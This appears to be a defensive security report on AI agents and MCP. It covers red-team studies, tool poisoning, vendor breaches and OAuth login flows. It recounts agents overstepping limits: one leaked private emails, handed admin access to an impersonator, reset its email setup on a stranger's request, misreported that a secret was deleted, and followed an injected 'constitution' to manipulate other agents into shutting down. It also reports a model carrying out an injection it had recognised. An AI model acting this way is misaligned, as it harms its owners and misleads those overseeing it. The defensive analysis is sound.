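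Attackers with a reason to keep trying can succeed often. In a public contest Uchibeke ran with a $5,000 bounty, social engineering worked on the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy. Contestants tried to persuade the model directly, so this figure isn't comparable with the benchmark rates for hidden instructions.

### Two weeks with six agents

In early 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and elsewhere left six agents running for two weeks and invited colleagues to break them (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Benchmarks, by contrast, usually give an agent one task and one attack.

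Each agent ran on its own virtual machine with OpenClaw, the personal assistant software. The agents had files that served as their memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, and shell access, in some cases with administrator rights. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, and twenty researchers tested what other people could make it do. They found at least ten significant security breaches.

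Some breaches needed no technical skill. An agent named Jarvis managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted a fictional owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details. It refused when a stranger asked directly for the Social Security number, but when the same stranger asked for the full email, Jarvis sent it unredacted. Another agent, Ash, gave a list of 124 emails to a stranger who claimed to be in a hurry, and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with that person.

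Ash's identity check also worked in one channel but failed in another. A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the user ID didn't match and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. There it accepted the researcher as Chris, deleted its memory files on request and handed over administrative access. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one found this method, as one would expect when repeated attempts raise the odds of success.

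One indirect injection in the study lasted much longer than a single email would. A researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for the Discord server and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could edit the document online at any time and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. When reminded of the date, Ash followed the new rules and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it shared the link with another agent without being prompted. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a policy page that an outsider can edit.

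The agents did not follow instructions that researchers had hidden in encoded text or images, and more than 14 variations with fake administrator tags also failed. The simpler approach of politely asking for a whole email may have worked better because it resembles normal work, while these tricks resemble well-known attacks.

The researchers didn't try to estimate how often agents fail, and they didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. They also gave the agents few restrictions and used immature software that often failed to run scheduled tasks. The study is good evidence that such breaches can happen, but a shop can't use it to estimate its monthly risk.

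It does show that an agent can cause damage while trying to help. A researcher who wasn't the owner asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup, and did so once the researcher agreed. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to reinstall the email setup. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that agents had also reached outside systems without authorisation and without an attacker's prompting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions such disclosures in explaining a higher risk rating.

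Kodathala classifies seven of the study's eleven main cases as failures of identity or authorisation, in which an agent did something no authorised person had requested. Kodathala also turned the published incidents into eight attack scenarios and tried them on 15 models. The best model refused every attack and the worst refused 38%. With only eight scenarios, small differences between models mean little. Still, the most expensive model refused only half the attacks, so the shop can't assume paying more for a model will make its refunds safer.

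## Outside tools, vendors and integrations

The refund shop can protect its own keys and servers and still lose data through a supplier's systems. Its agent might track parcels through a courier's MCP server and use a package from a public registry to remember past conversations, and an outside data platform might copy the shop's orders every night. Each connection gives access to people the shop didn't choose, including the supplier's staff, the supplier's own suppliers and anyone who breaks into the systems of either company.

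### Instructions in a tool's description

The model chooses among the tools on the courier's MCP server by reading descriptions that the courier wrote. The protocol doesn't limit their length or content. In tool poisoning, the server's operator or an intruder inserts instructions to the model in these descriptions. This is a kind of prompt injection that can reach the model before it has read any email.

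A poisoned tool description might tell the model to include the customer's full order history in every parcel query. If the model complies, the courier's server receives the history as an ordinary argument. The description can also give instructions about a tool on a different server, such as the one that sends the shop's mail, in which case the poisoned tool never has to run.

The user may approve a tool without seeing the instructions hidden in its metadata. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists zero-width characters as one way to hide them from a human reviewer. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines how the approval screen differs from the model's input in three server implementations.

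An operator can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it, a trick known as a rug pull. The official MCP registry, where developers publish their servers, wouldn't show the change because it doesn't record tool descriptions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, could therefore compare only each server's own short description, its packages and its network address. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while their identifiers stayed the same. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server had moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but a user's software can't tell a routine move from a takeover.

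### A test on 18 models

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, measured how often tool poisoning attacks work. In July 2026, they ran 18 models through agents built with eleven popular frameworks (the code libraries that connect a model to its tools) and a twelfth set-up without a framework.

Each agent used two MCP servers. The legitimate one offered tools for handling files and sending web requests, and the malicious one delivered one of 45 attacks, most of them in tool descriptions. The researchers planted a secret in the agent's folder and gave the agent a harmless task. A decoy web server recorded anything that arrived at the attacker's address. An attack succeeded if the agent acted on it, for example by reading the planted file or calling a tool with the attacker's address.

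After the researchers excluded errors and unsupported combinations, 2,113 of 9,215 attacks had succeeded, or 22.9%. The choice of model made an enormous difference.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

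The secret reached the decoy in 255 runs, about 2.8% of the total. That figure understates the danger, because in 1,067 other runs the agent put the attacker's address in a call to a tool on the malicious server. In this experiment the call only returned a dummy reply, but a real attacker would have kept whatever it contained.

The framework mattered much less. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the twelve set-ups, and none inspected the descriptions or checked whether they had changed. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, mainly because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, and some attacks relied on copying a name. Only ten attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, but in four of them the model identified the prompt injection and then carried it out anyway.

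The best models' scores may overstate their resistance to attack, because the attacks were based on published techniques that could have been in their training data. PromptArmor's purpose-built attacks, which were not confined to tool descriptions, succeeded 10% of the time against the newer Claude Fable 5.2. The rates for particular kinds of attack are also uncertain. Invisible characters never worked, for instance, but judging by the number of runs, the researchers tried only one such attack on each combination of model and framework.

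Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations responsible for agent software, which rejected all five. The MCP development kit's maintainers said the application should review tool calls. LangChain, the most widely used framework in the study, replied that its library was supposed to pass the information on unchanged. Microsoft argued that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, which its documentation tells users to trust.

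Microsoft's argument is sound for a local server. As Padilla explains, a local server runs under the user's identity and can access the user's files, so a malicious one can steal them without manipulating a model. A remote server doesn't have this access. The courier, for example, can't open the shop's order database, so a poisoned description may be its only way to get the orders.

Criminals don't yet seem to use the technique much. Kraishan's scanner searched the code of 14,353 registered servers for openly malicious instructions and found none. But it recovered tool descriptions from only about a third of the repositories and would have missed disguised wording.

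### Malicious packages

MemTensor publishes MemOS, an open-source memory system for AI agents. Zanki (2026) reports in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* that somebody compromised two of MemTensor's genuine packages in September 2026: a plugin for OpenClaw on the npm registry and MemoryOS on PyPI. Both packages installed a program that stole developers' secrets on Windows, Linux and macOS.

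ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), a summary of press coverage, adds that the attackers reportedly obtained publishing credentials through MemTensor's automated release system. The npm version ran when the agent's gateway started or the agent recalled a memory, and it also received the user's prompt. The PyPI version ran as soon as a program loaded the package. As with the poisoned release of LiteLLM, developers got the malware from the project's official page.

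Other attackers invent their own projects. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. On Windows, they launched a credential stealer before the agent's first tool call, so having the user approve every call would not have stopped it. According to Antipov's *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (2026), a worm on npm steals developers' keys and then uses a fake MCP server to infect their AI coding assistants.

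### How a vendor gets into a customer's cloud account

A data platform vendor needs access to its customers' data. On AWS, a customer can grant this access through a cross-account role, which is safer than giving the vendor a long-lived key. The customer creates a role in its own AWS account, lists what the role may do, and adds a trust policy that lets the vendor's AWS account use it. When the vendor has work to do, it asks AWS for the role and receives temporary credentials.

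The trust policy usually also requires an External ID, a code that the vendor assigns to each customer. It guards against the confused deputy problem, in which a dishonest customer gives the vendor the name of another company's role to get that company's data. The vendor sends the dishonest customer's code with the request, and AWS refuses because the code doesn't match the one in the other company's trust policy.

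This arrangement avoids giving the vendor long-lived keys, but the vendor still has credentials for its own AWS account. Anyone who steals those credentials can request the customers' roles as the vendor would.

### Qubole, October 2026

Qubole is a platform for processing large amounts of data in its customers' cloud accounts. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) is Wiz's reconstruction of the attack.

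1. On 14 October, somebody used credentials from Qubole's AWS account to request roles in customers' accounts. The requests came through a commercial VPN.
2. From 15 October, most requests came from a rented server.
3. On 18 October, the intruder began using a second identity from Qubole's account, one that also carried Qubole's legitimate traffic. The same day, the intruder entered several customers' accounts in quick succession.
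4. Inside each account, the intruder listed databases, servers and storage, then read passwords and keys from the places where AWS customers usually keep them.
5. The intruder tested some of the stolen credentials, including ones for Microsoft's and Okta's login systems.
6. The intruder downloaded files from whatever storage each role could read, in some cases everything in it. The activity continued until 26 October.

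Every role request attributed to the intruder contained an External ID, and every one succeeded.

Sentra, the security company that discovered the attack, published an account of it, *One Stolen Vendor Key, Every Customer’s Data Exposed* (2026). The intruder first tried one unimportant role and copied thousands of customer profiles, then took about a second to assume each of the other roles. At one point the intruder read about 100 passwords and keys in seven minutes. The intruder didn't alter or delete anything in the customers' accounts, which made the theft harder to notice.

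Sentra counts more than a dozen hacked organisations but also says the attack affected "dozens" of Qubole customers. *Over a Dozen Organizations Hit in Qubole Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) gives the lower figure.

Many of the victims had stopped using Qubole but left the trust policy in place, and AWS continued to honour it. In most of the environments that Morrow and colleagues studied, the intruder's requests were the only ones from Qubole's account all month. Sentra found that the roles had been dormant since the spring and could read nearly all the data the intruder wanted.

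Renewing credentials isn't enough to close such access, because it doesn't end temporary sessions that AWS has already issued, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Qubole : des accès cloud oubliés exposent les entreprises au vol de données* (2026). The article also mentions a smaller campaign between 8 and 11 October, in which somebody used AWS keys that customers had created for Qubole. Investigators haven't established a link between this campaign and the larger one, but the older method of handing over a key didn't protect those customers either.

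### Salesloft Drift and Airbyte

A similar theft in August 2025 involved OAuth tokens. Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is a chat agent for company websites. It held tokens that connected it to many customers' Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales and support records. Google's threat analysts reported that a thief used the tokens between 8 and 18 August to export data from customers' accounts, and estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected. Salesloft later said that the intruder had entered its GitHub account months earlier, then reached Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens there.

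The attackers in the Drift and Qubole cases used credentials that customers had set Salesforce or AWS to accept, so they didn't have to break into any customer's systems. They also searched the stolen data for more passwords and keys, which could give them access to systems the vendor had never been connected to. Each token stolen from Drift gave access to one customer's connection, whereas a couple of Qubole identities were enough to request roles from many customers. Drift was widely used at the time, but some of Qubole's victims had forgotten about the vendor.

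Airbyte, which copies data between its customers' systems, had a breach in November 2026 that combined a vendor's stored credentials with a malicious release. Airbyte's chief executive, Tricot (2026), writes in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* that an intruder got in through an MCP server with weak security controls and a tool for building connections that could reach Airbyte's internal network. For about 20% of its cloud customers, Airbyte either confirmed that the intruder had read their credentials or could not rule it out. It found no evidence that the intruder took the data Airbyte was copying.

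Nine days after first breaking in, the intruder published tampered versions of Airbyte's software, which for a few hours could send credentials to an outside server. Customers of Airbyte's hybrid product were not affected by the breach because the part that handles their data runs on their own infrastructure, fully isolated from Airbyte's cloud. This setup protects the data well, but customers have to run more of the system themselves.

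### AI features that nobody chose to connect

A company that can list every vendor it signed up for may still not know that one of them has added an AI agent to a product it already uses. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) gives the example of Slack Code, a coding agent launched in August 2026. When an employee tags the agent in a Slack conversation, it reads the conversation, writes code and proposes the change on GitHub. There is no new contract or installation to prompt a security review.

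Companies often track their software through single sign-on, which lets employees use one company login for many products. In the environments the article's figures come from, about 1,280 outside products contained AI, but only about 282 used single sign-on, so the other thousand or so don't appear in the company's login system by default.

The article promotes Reco, a company that sells security for AI agents, and the figures appear to come from Reco's own report. They don't show how many companies Reco studied, or how many of the thousand products had access to anything sensitive. A spelling checker in a web form counts the same as an agent that can read every support ticket. The figures are reasonable evidence that login records miss most such products, but a poor guide to how dangerous those products are.

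Single sign-on wouldn't reveal everything about the other 282 either. For example, it records that an employee opened the help desk software, but the software's new AI assistant may read customers' letters through a connection the shop approved years ago. To find that access, the shop would have to check which OAuth grants and API keys the product holds and read the vendor's release notes.

### Which remedies would have worked

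The table compares the usual remedies with four of the problems described above.

| Remedy | Poisoned tool descriptions | MemTensor packages | Qubole | Salesloft Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the vendor at the start | Might catch visible instructions | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help |
| Pinning versions | Catches later changes if the pin covers the description | Protects users who stay on a clean version | No effect | No effect |
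| Signed tool descriptions | Catch tampering by outsiders | No effect on malicious code | No effect | No effect |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the loss | Limit what stolen keys can open | Limit the loss | Limit the loss |
| External ID for each customer | No effect | No effect | Failed | No effect |
| Expiry of unused access | No effect | No effect | Would have closed most of the roles | Closes only idle connections |

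An initial review can weed out a fake project or a careless vendor, but it doesn't catch every risk. The MemTensor packages were genuine, and Qubole's customers had set up their roles as AWS recommends. Reviews also go out of date. Kraishan found that, among the registered MCP servers that changed at all, the median server first changed on the day of publication. Popularity is a poor guide too, since a project's number of stars had almost no correlation with the weaknesses found in its code.

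Rechecking everything at intervals takes a lot of work, and it is hard to know where to look. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed 19,099 servers in the MCP registry for 89 days. Only 3.3% changed their short registry description within 30 days. An auditor who rechecked the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about a fifth of the later description changes among servers already known. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, with occasional sweeps of the whole registry. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and it changes if anyone edits the text. The same method would work for tool descriptions, which Bharti didn't study.

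An automatic scan of tool descriptions is less reliable. The scan that Shaikh and Montaruli tested rejected 20 of their 45 attacks. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they named another tool, as helpful instructions often do.

Pinning means not updating until somebody has checked the new version. A developer who had pinned an earlier MemTensor release would have been safe, but one who installed the package for the first time that day could have pinned the malware. A remote server's version number gives little assurance that its behaviour hasn't changed. *ProbeID* (2026) replayed the same requests to 16 MCP servers for up to 77 days, and seven tools changed their behaviour while every recorded server version stayed the same, although one of the seven reports current conditions, so its answers should change. The paper's proposed check, which compares a tool's answers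 with earlier ones, refused only three of the seven. In a separate simulated rug pull, it cut the share of calls that returned wrong values from 6.3% to 1.7%.

A signature shows that the text came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. A dishonest courier could still sign its own poisoned description. Signing whole packages might not have stopped the MemTensor attack either, because if the release system signed each version automatically, an attacker who controlled that system could have obtained a valid signature.

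The External ID failed at Qubole because it is meant to stop one customer from misusing an honest vendor, not to stop an attacker inside the vendor. A vendor needs its customers' External IDs to work, so such an attacker may find them. Similarly, binding each token to one server wouldn't have protected Drift's customers, because the attacker used the tokens at Salesforce, where they were meant to be used.

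Expiry would have made the greatest difference at Qubole. If a role was last used at the end of May, a rule that removes access after 90 idle days would have removed its access before September. AWS doesn't delete idle roles automatically, so the customer has to set up the check. The drawback is that the rule would keep removing a role needed only for the annual accounts. For a role in daily use, the customer can still narrow what it may read. The shop's data platform, for example, needs the order table but not the folder of database backups.

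The customer can also restrict the network addresses a vendor can connect from. Sentra saw no activity from Qubole's own network during the attack, so a trust policy that accepted only Qubole's usual addresses would have refused every request unless the thief found a way to send them from inside Qubole. In the Drift case, the login company Okta reported that a similar restriction had blocked an attempt to use a stolen token on its Salesforce account. The vendor has to keep its addresses stable and tell customers before changing them, or the nightly copy of the shop's orders will fail.

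## Proving who is calling and on whose behalf

AWS accepted the Qubole intruder's requests because they carried valid credentials, even though most of the requests came from a rented server outside Qubole's network. The credentials showed that the caller had the right secret, but not which program was calling. With an agent, it also matters whom the program is working for. When the refund agent opens an order record, the order service should be able to check both that the refund agent sent the request and which member of staff it is acting for.

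### Keys, tokens and program identities

Static API keys do not prove identity, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If the refund agent, a reporting script and a developer's laptop all use the same payments key, the payments company sees one caller. After a wrongful refund, its log may not show which one sent the request, and the shop has to replace the key in all three places.

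An OAuth access token can record which user authorized it, what it permits, which service it is for and when it expires. But most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them.

A company can also issue an identity to the running program itself. NIST names the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) as one existing standard for this. A trusted service on the machine checks details such as which account runs the program and which software image it came from. If these match what an administrator registered, the service gives the program a short-lived certificate or token with a name such as `spiffe://shop.example/refund-agent`. The software renews this credential automatically, so nobody has to keep a permanent secret in a settings file.

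The shop has to run the service that issues these identities, and other companies have to accept them. Identifying an agent is also harder on an employee's laptop, where it often runs under the employee's account, so everything it does looks like the employee's work. NIST warns that companies lose accountability this way, as they do when people give an agent their password.

A program identity doesn't show whether the refund agent is working for Maria, who runs the support team, or for one of her colleagues, so the shop also needs an OAuth token. Neither credential stops an injected instruction, because the agent that follows it is still the refund agent.

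### Logging in to a remote MCP server

The current MCP specification came out on 28 July 2026. It was the protocol's fifth release, and by then developers were downloading the MCP development kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

Suppose Maria connects the refund agent to the courier's MCP server. The agent's software is the client. An authorisation server, which the courier or another company may run, logs Maria in and issues the token. The login goes like this:

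1. **Discovery.** The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server answers with a 401 error and points to a document that names its authorisation server. The client then fetches the authorisation server's description of itself. It must discard the description if the issuer named there differs from the one it looked up, because otherwise an attacker's server could pose as the courier's.
2. **Client identification.** The client gives the authorisation server an ID and a return address, where the browser should go after the login. The authorisation server must check that this address exactly matches one registered for the client. This blocks open redirection, in which an attacker changes the address and receives the result of the login.
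3. **Preparing the proof.** The client invents a long random string, called the verifier, and keeps it secret. It sends only a hash of the verifier, called the challenge, with the login request. This is the first half of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange).
4. **Consent.** Maria logs in with her browser, sees which program wants access, and agrees. A program she has never approved should not get past this step.
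5. **Return.** The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code. The client should check that a random value it sent at the start has come back unchanged, so that an attacker can't slip in the result of a different login. It also checks who issued the reply.
6. **Token issue.** The client sends the code and the verifier to the authorisation server, which hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge. Somebody who has intercepted only the code can't exchange it for a token.
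7. **Audience check.** The client sends the token with every request to the courier's MCP server, which must verify that the token was issued for it. Otherwise the operator of another MCP server could take a token that Maria's client had sent there and use it at the courier's.

The PKCE calculation is short:

challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

SHA-256 is a hash function that nobody knows how to reverse, and BASE64URL turns the result into characters that fit in a web address. Someone who sees the challenge therefore can't work out the verifier from it. OAuth has an older "plain" method in which the challenge and the verifier are identical, so anyone who sees the login request has both. MCP clients must use the hash whenever they technically can.

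The audience check requires the client to name the MCP server it wants to use, both when it starts the login and when it requests the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that this binds the token to that server only if the authorisation server supports the feature. The same document forbids an MCP server from passing a client's token to another API. If the courier's MCP server needs data from a separate warehouse system, it must get its own token for that system.

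Such intermediaries can also become confused deputies. Suppose an MCP server connects agents to a mail provider using one fixed client ID. Once Maria has approved that ID, the mail provider may skip its consent page. An attacker could then register a program with the MCP server and send Maria a link that gives the program access to her mail without asking her again. The MCP server must therefore get her consent for each newly registered client before it forwards her to the mail provider.

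The client should request only the permissions listed in the MCP server's first reply. If the reply lists none, the client requests every permission the server says it supports, which could be far more than the task needs. When a longer task needs another permission, the client should request a new token that also covers the old ones, so it doesn't lose access partway through. An agent's access can therefore grow during a task, and this procedure has no step for reducing it.

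### The issuer check

The July specification added a required check in step 5 against mix-up attacks. Suppose the refund agent also connects to a gift-wrapping service whose authorisation server belongs to an attacker. Maria starts a login there, but the attacker's server forwards her browser to the courier's genuine login page. If she approves, the courier's authorisation server returns a code to the client. The client treats the code as coming from the gift-wrapping service's authorisation server, so it sends the code to the attacker. PKCE doesn't help, because the client sends the verifier along with the code.

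Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, a security vendor's blog post, explains why MCP is especially exposed to this. One client may hold registrations with a dozen authorisation servers, some of which it discovered while running, and an attacker needs to control only one of them.

To prevent a mix-up, the client must record the expected issuer before it opens the browser. If the reply names an issuer, the client must compare the two names character by character and stop if they differ. It must also reject a reply that doesn't name an issuer if the authorisation server advertised that it would include one.

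However, authorisation servers are only advised to include their name. If the courier's server omits it and the attacker's server did not advertise that it sends one, the client continues and the attack can still work. Maria's protection therefore depends partly on how the courier set up its login. A later version of the Model Context Protocol is expected to make the name mandatory.

The July release contained six such authorisation changes. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of them introduced a new concept, since companies that use OAuth have dealt with the same problems for years.

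### From open registration to metadata documents

A conventional OAuth client gets its ID in advance. The developer of a mail app, for example, registers it once with each big mail provider. This doesn't work well for an AI application that may connect to thousands of MCP servers its developer has never heard of. MCP first handled this with dynamic client registration, in which a program sends the authorisation server its name and return addresses and immediately gets an ID. But an attacker's program can do the same under a familiar name.

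With the newer method, the client's ID is the web address of a short public document about the client. The refund agent's might look like this:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://shop.example/agents/refund.json",
  "client_name": "Shop refund agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://shop.example/agents/callback"]
}
```

The authorisation server fetches the document, checks that the `client_id` in it exactly matches the document's address, and accepts only the return addresses the document lists. An attacker can copy the name but can't publish a document on the shop's domain.

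The attacker can still publish such a document on another domain and call the client "Shop refund agent". If Maria reads only the name on the consent page, she may approve the client. The authorisation server must show her the host name of the return address, and it may accept only clients from trusted domains. Neither measure works well for a program on Maria's computer, whose return address is "localhost". Another program there could use the same address, so the authorisation server should display an extra warning. Fetching documents from addresses that strangers supply also creates a risk of server-side request forgery, the attack that Padilla found in a document-processing server.

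Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets an order of preference for clients that support every registration method. They should use an ID registered in advance if they have one, then a metadata document, then dynamic registration, and ask the user only if all of these fail. A client must not reuse one authorisation server's credentials at another, but it can use the same metadata document at any server that supports that method.

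Dynamic registration will remain in use for some time. MCP deprecated it in July 2026, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so the earliest it could be removed is July 2027.

### Letting the employer decide

If a company's employees each connect ten MCP servers, the company has to rely on each employee to judge ten consent pages. When someone leaves, it also has to find and withdraw that person's approvals. An optional MCP extension, enterprise-managed authorisation, moves these decisions to the identity provider, the system that handles the company's logins.

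Under Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, an employee logs in to the AI application with the company account, and the identity provider gives the application a signed statement of who the employee is. The application sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for access to a particular MCP server. If company policy allows it, the identity provider issues a second signed statement, called an ID-JAG. The application exchanges the ID-JAG for an ordinary access token at the MCP server's authorisation server, and the employee never sees that server's consent page.

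The extension became stable on 18 June 2026, according to gentic.news. Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic has added it to Claude and Microsoft to Visual Studio Code, and Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase support it on their MCP servers, according to Model Context Protocol.

Employees who use this route can't approve a misleading consent page or connect a personal account by mistake, but one bad decision by an administrator now applies to the whole company. Model Context Protocol says that access ends immediately when an administrator revokes it. This presumably means the identity provider stops approving new tokens, since an MCP server that doesn't check with the provider would accept an existing token until it expires. The extension suits employees better than the refund agent, which works at night when nobody is logged in. A separate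 optional extension covers background programs.

### What the specification requires

| Part of the 2026-07-28 specification | Status |
|---|---|
| Having any authorisation at all | Optional |
| Following this specification, for remote servers that have it | Recommended |
| MCP server names its authorisation server | Mandatory |
| Client uses PKCE, and stops if the authorisation server doesn't advertise support | Mandatory |
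| Client names the MCP server that the token is for | Mandatory |
| MCP server rejects tokens meant for others | Mandatory |
| Client checks the issuer's name if the reply contains one | Mandatory |
| Authorisation server includes its name in the reply | Recommended |
| Short-lived access tokens | Recommended |
| Client metadata documents | Recommended |
| Dynamic client registration | Optional and deprecated |
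| Enterprise-managed authorisation | Optional extension |

The mandatory rules apply only to servers that have chosen to use authorisation.

### What Zhou and colleagues found on real servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many servers make that choice and how well they carry it out. The researchers collected 28,715 possible addresses from the search engines FOFA and Shodan, sent each one an MCP greeting, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. They checked 100 of these by hand, and all but one were MCP servers.

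Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication, 2,312 (29%) relied on static tokens or API keys, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, from which any caller could get more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers. They logged in with their own accounts through Visual Studio Code's AI assistant, recorded the traffic, and sent altered requests. Their software raised 379 alerts. They confirmed 325 of these by hand and found at least one flaw in every server.

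| Flaw | Servers | What it lets an attacker do |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 | Have a victim's login code sent to the attacker's site |
| PKCE is missing or weakened | 81 | Exchange an intercepted code for a token |
| The consent page doesn't show the return address | 72 | Hide where the code will go |
| The server accepts a changed return address | 28 | Divert the code by editing a login link |
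| The server accepts client IDs that nobody registered | 12 | Pose as a familiar application |
| The MCP login uses PKCE, but the upstream login doesn't | 12 | Attack the weaker login |
| An unprotected return address travels inside another value | 7 | Edit it and divert the code |
| A login code works more than once | 6 | Get further tokens from a used code |
| The random value from the start of the login is missing or predictable | 3 | Slip a different login into the client |

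These counts add up to 335, and the paper doesn't explain the difference from its total of 325.

Attackers exploit the most common flaw through a genuine login page. An attacker registers a client whose return address is the attacker's site, then sends the victim a login link. If the victim logs in and approves, the authorisation server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token for the victim's account. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the login and knows the verifier. The researchers confirmed the attack on a server that gives coding agents access to error reports. Seven of the nine entries they obtained in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities concern this flaw.

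Dynamic registration is designed to let unknown programs register, and it leaves the user to approve each one. Users can hardly judge a request if the approval page doesn't show where the code will go, as was the case on 72 servers.

The PKCE figure probably sounds worse than it is, because the researchers counted any server that accepts logins without PKCE, even though a client that follows the MCP specification always uses it. In one case, a document-editing service accepted a changed return address and didn't require PKCE. Zhou and colleagues blame the combination, but an attacker who writes the login link can supply their own PKCE challenge, so the changed address alone may have been enough for the attack.

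Flaws also arise when an MCP server logs in to another company's service for the user, as 81 of the 119 servers did. One server for managing databases stored the return address in a value that passed through the user's browser and didn't protect it from changes. An attacker could edit the address, get a victim to click the link, and receive the victim's code after a genuine login at the other company. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the address on the server and sending only a meaningless reference through the browser.

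### Why the 119 are not a random sample

The 119 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study, and the researchers did not choose them at random. Testing a server that requires advance registration takes manual work, so they began with the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no login after all, 7 that behaved abnormally and 573 that they could not test. Of those 573, 316 were behind strict company access controls.

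This selection probably makes the results look worse than they would for OAuth servers in general. A company that restricts access to its server has probably been more careful with its login too. Since only 46% of the OAuth servers advertised dynamic registration, the flaw that affected 95.8% of the sample could affect at most about 46% of the whole group. The search engines also miss servers on private networks.

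Even excluding the registration flaws, 102 servers in the sample (85.7%) had at least one of the two flaws with PKCE and the consent page. OAuth security gaps are also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 97 of 100 OAuth login providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

The researchers partly blame how quickly the rules changed. MCP had no authentication requirement in November 2024, adopted OAuth in March 2025, added the audience check in June and made metadata documents the preferred option in November. Many developers seem to have implemented just enough of this for clients to connect. The study predates the July 2026 specification, so it doesn't show whether that version has helped.

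### A token that names the user and the agent

Once the login works, the token itself should show who is acting for whom. For calls to its own tools, the shop can run its own login server. A token for the refund agent might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" },
  "aud": "https://tools.shop.example/mcp",
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:create",
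  "exp": 1796472900
}
```

The fields give the issuer (`iss`), the user (`sub`), the acting agent (`act`), the audience (`aud`), the scope and the expiry time (`exp`). The expiry time is in seconds since the start of 1970 and here means 12:15 UTC on 5 December 2026. The login server signs the token, so nobody can change a field without invalidating the signature. If Maria had lent the agent her password instead, the order service would receive only her name.

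The refund agent sometimes asks a second agent to search the orders. It could pass on its own token, but then the second agent could issue refunds too. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, offers a better way:

1. The order-search agent gives the refund agent a short-lived token that proves its identity to the login server.
2. The refund agent sends this token to the login server together with its own, and asks for permission to read orders.
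3. The login server checks both tokens and the shop's policy, then issues a new token.
4. The refund agent passes the new token to the order-search agent.

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "order-search-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example/mcp",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1796472300
}
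```

The new token still names Maria, but it works only at the order service, permits only reading and expires ten minutes earlier. The outer `act` field names the current agent, and the inner one names the agent that delegated the task. After an incident, the shop can read the whole chain in its logs. The order service should base its decision on the current agent, since the standard treats earlier agents as information only.

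An attacker who tricks the order-search agent can't use this token to issue a refund, but can still make that agent request one from the refund agent.

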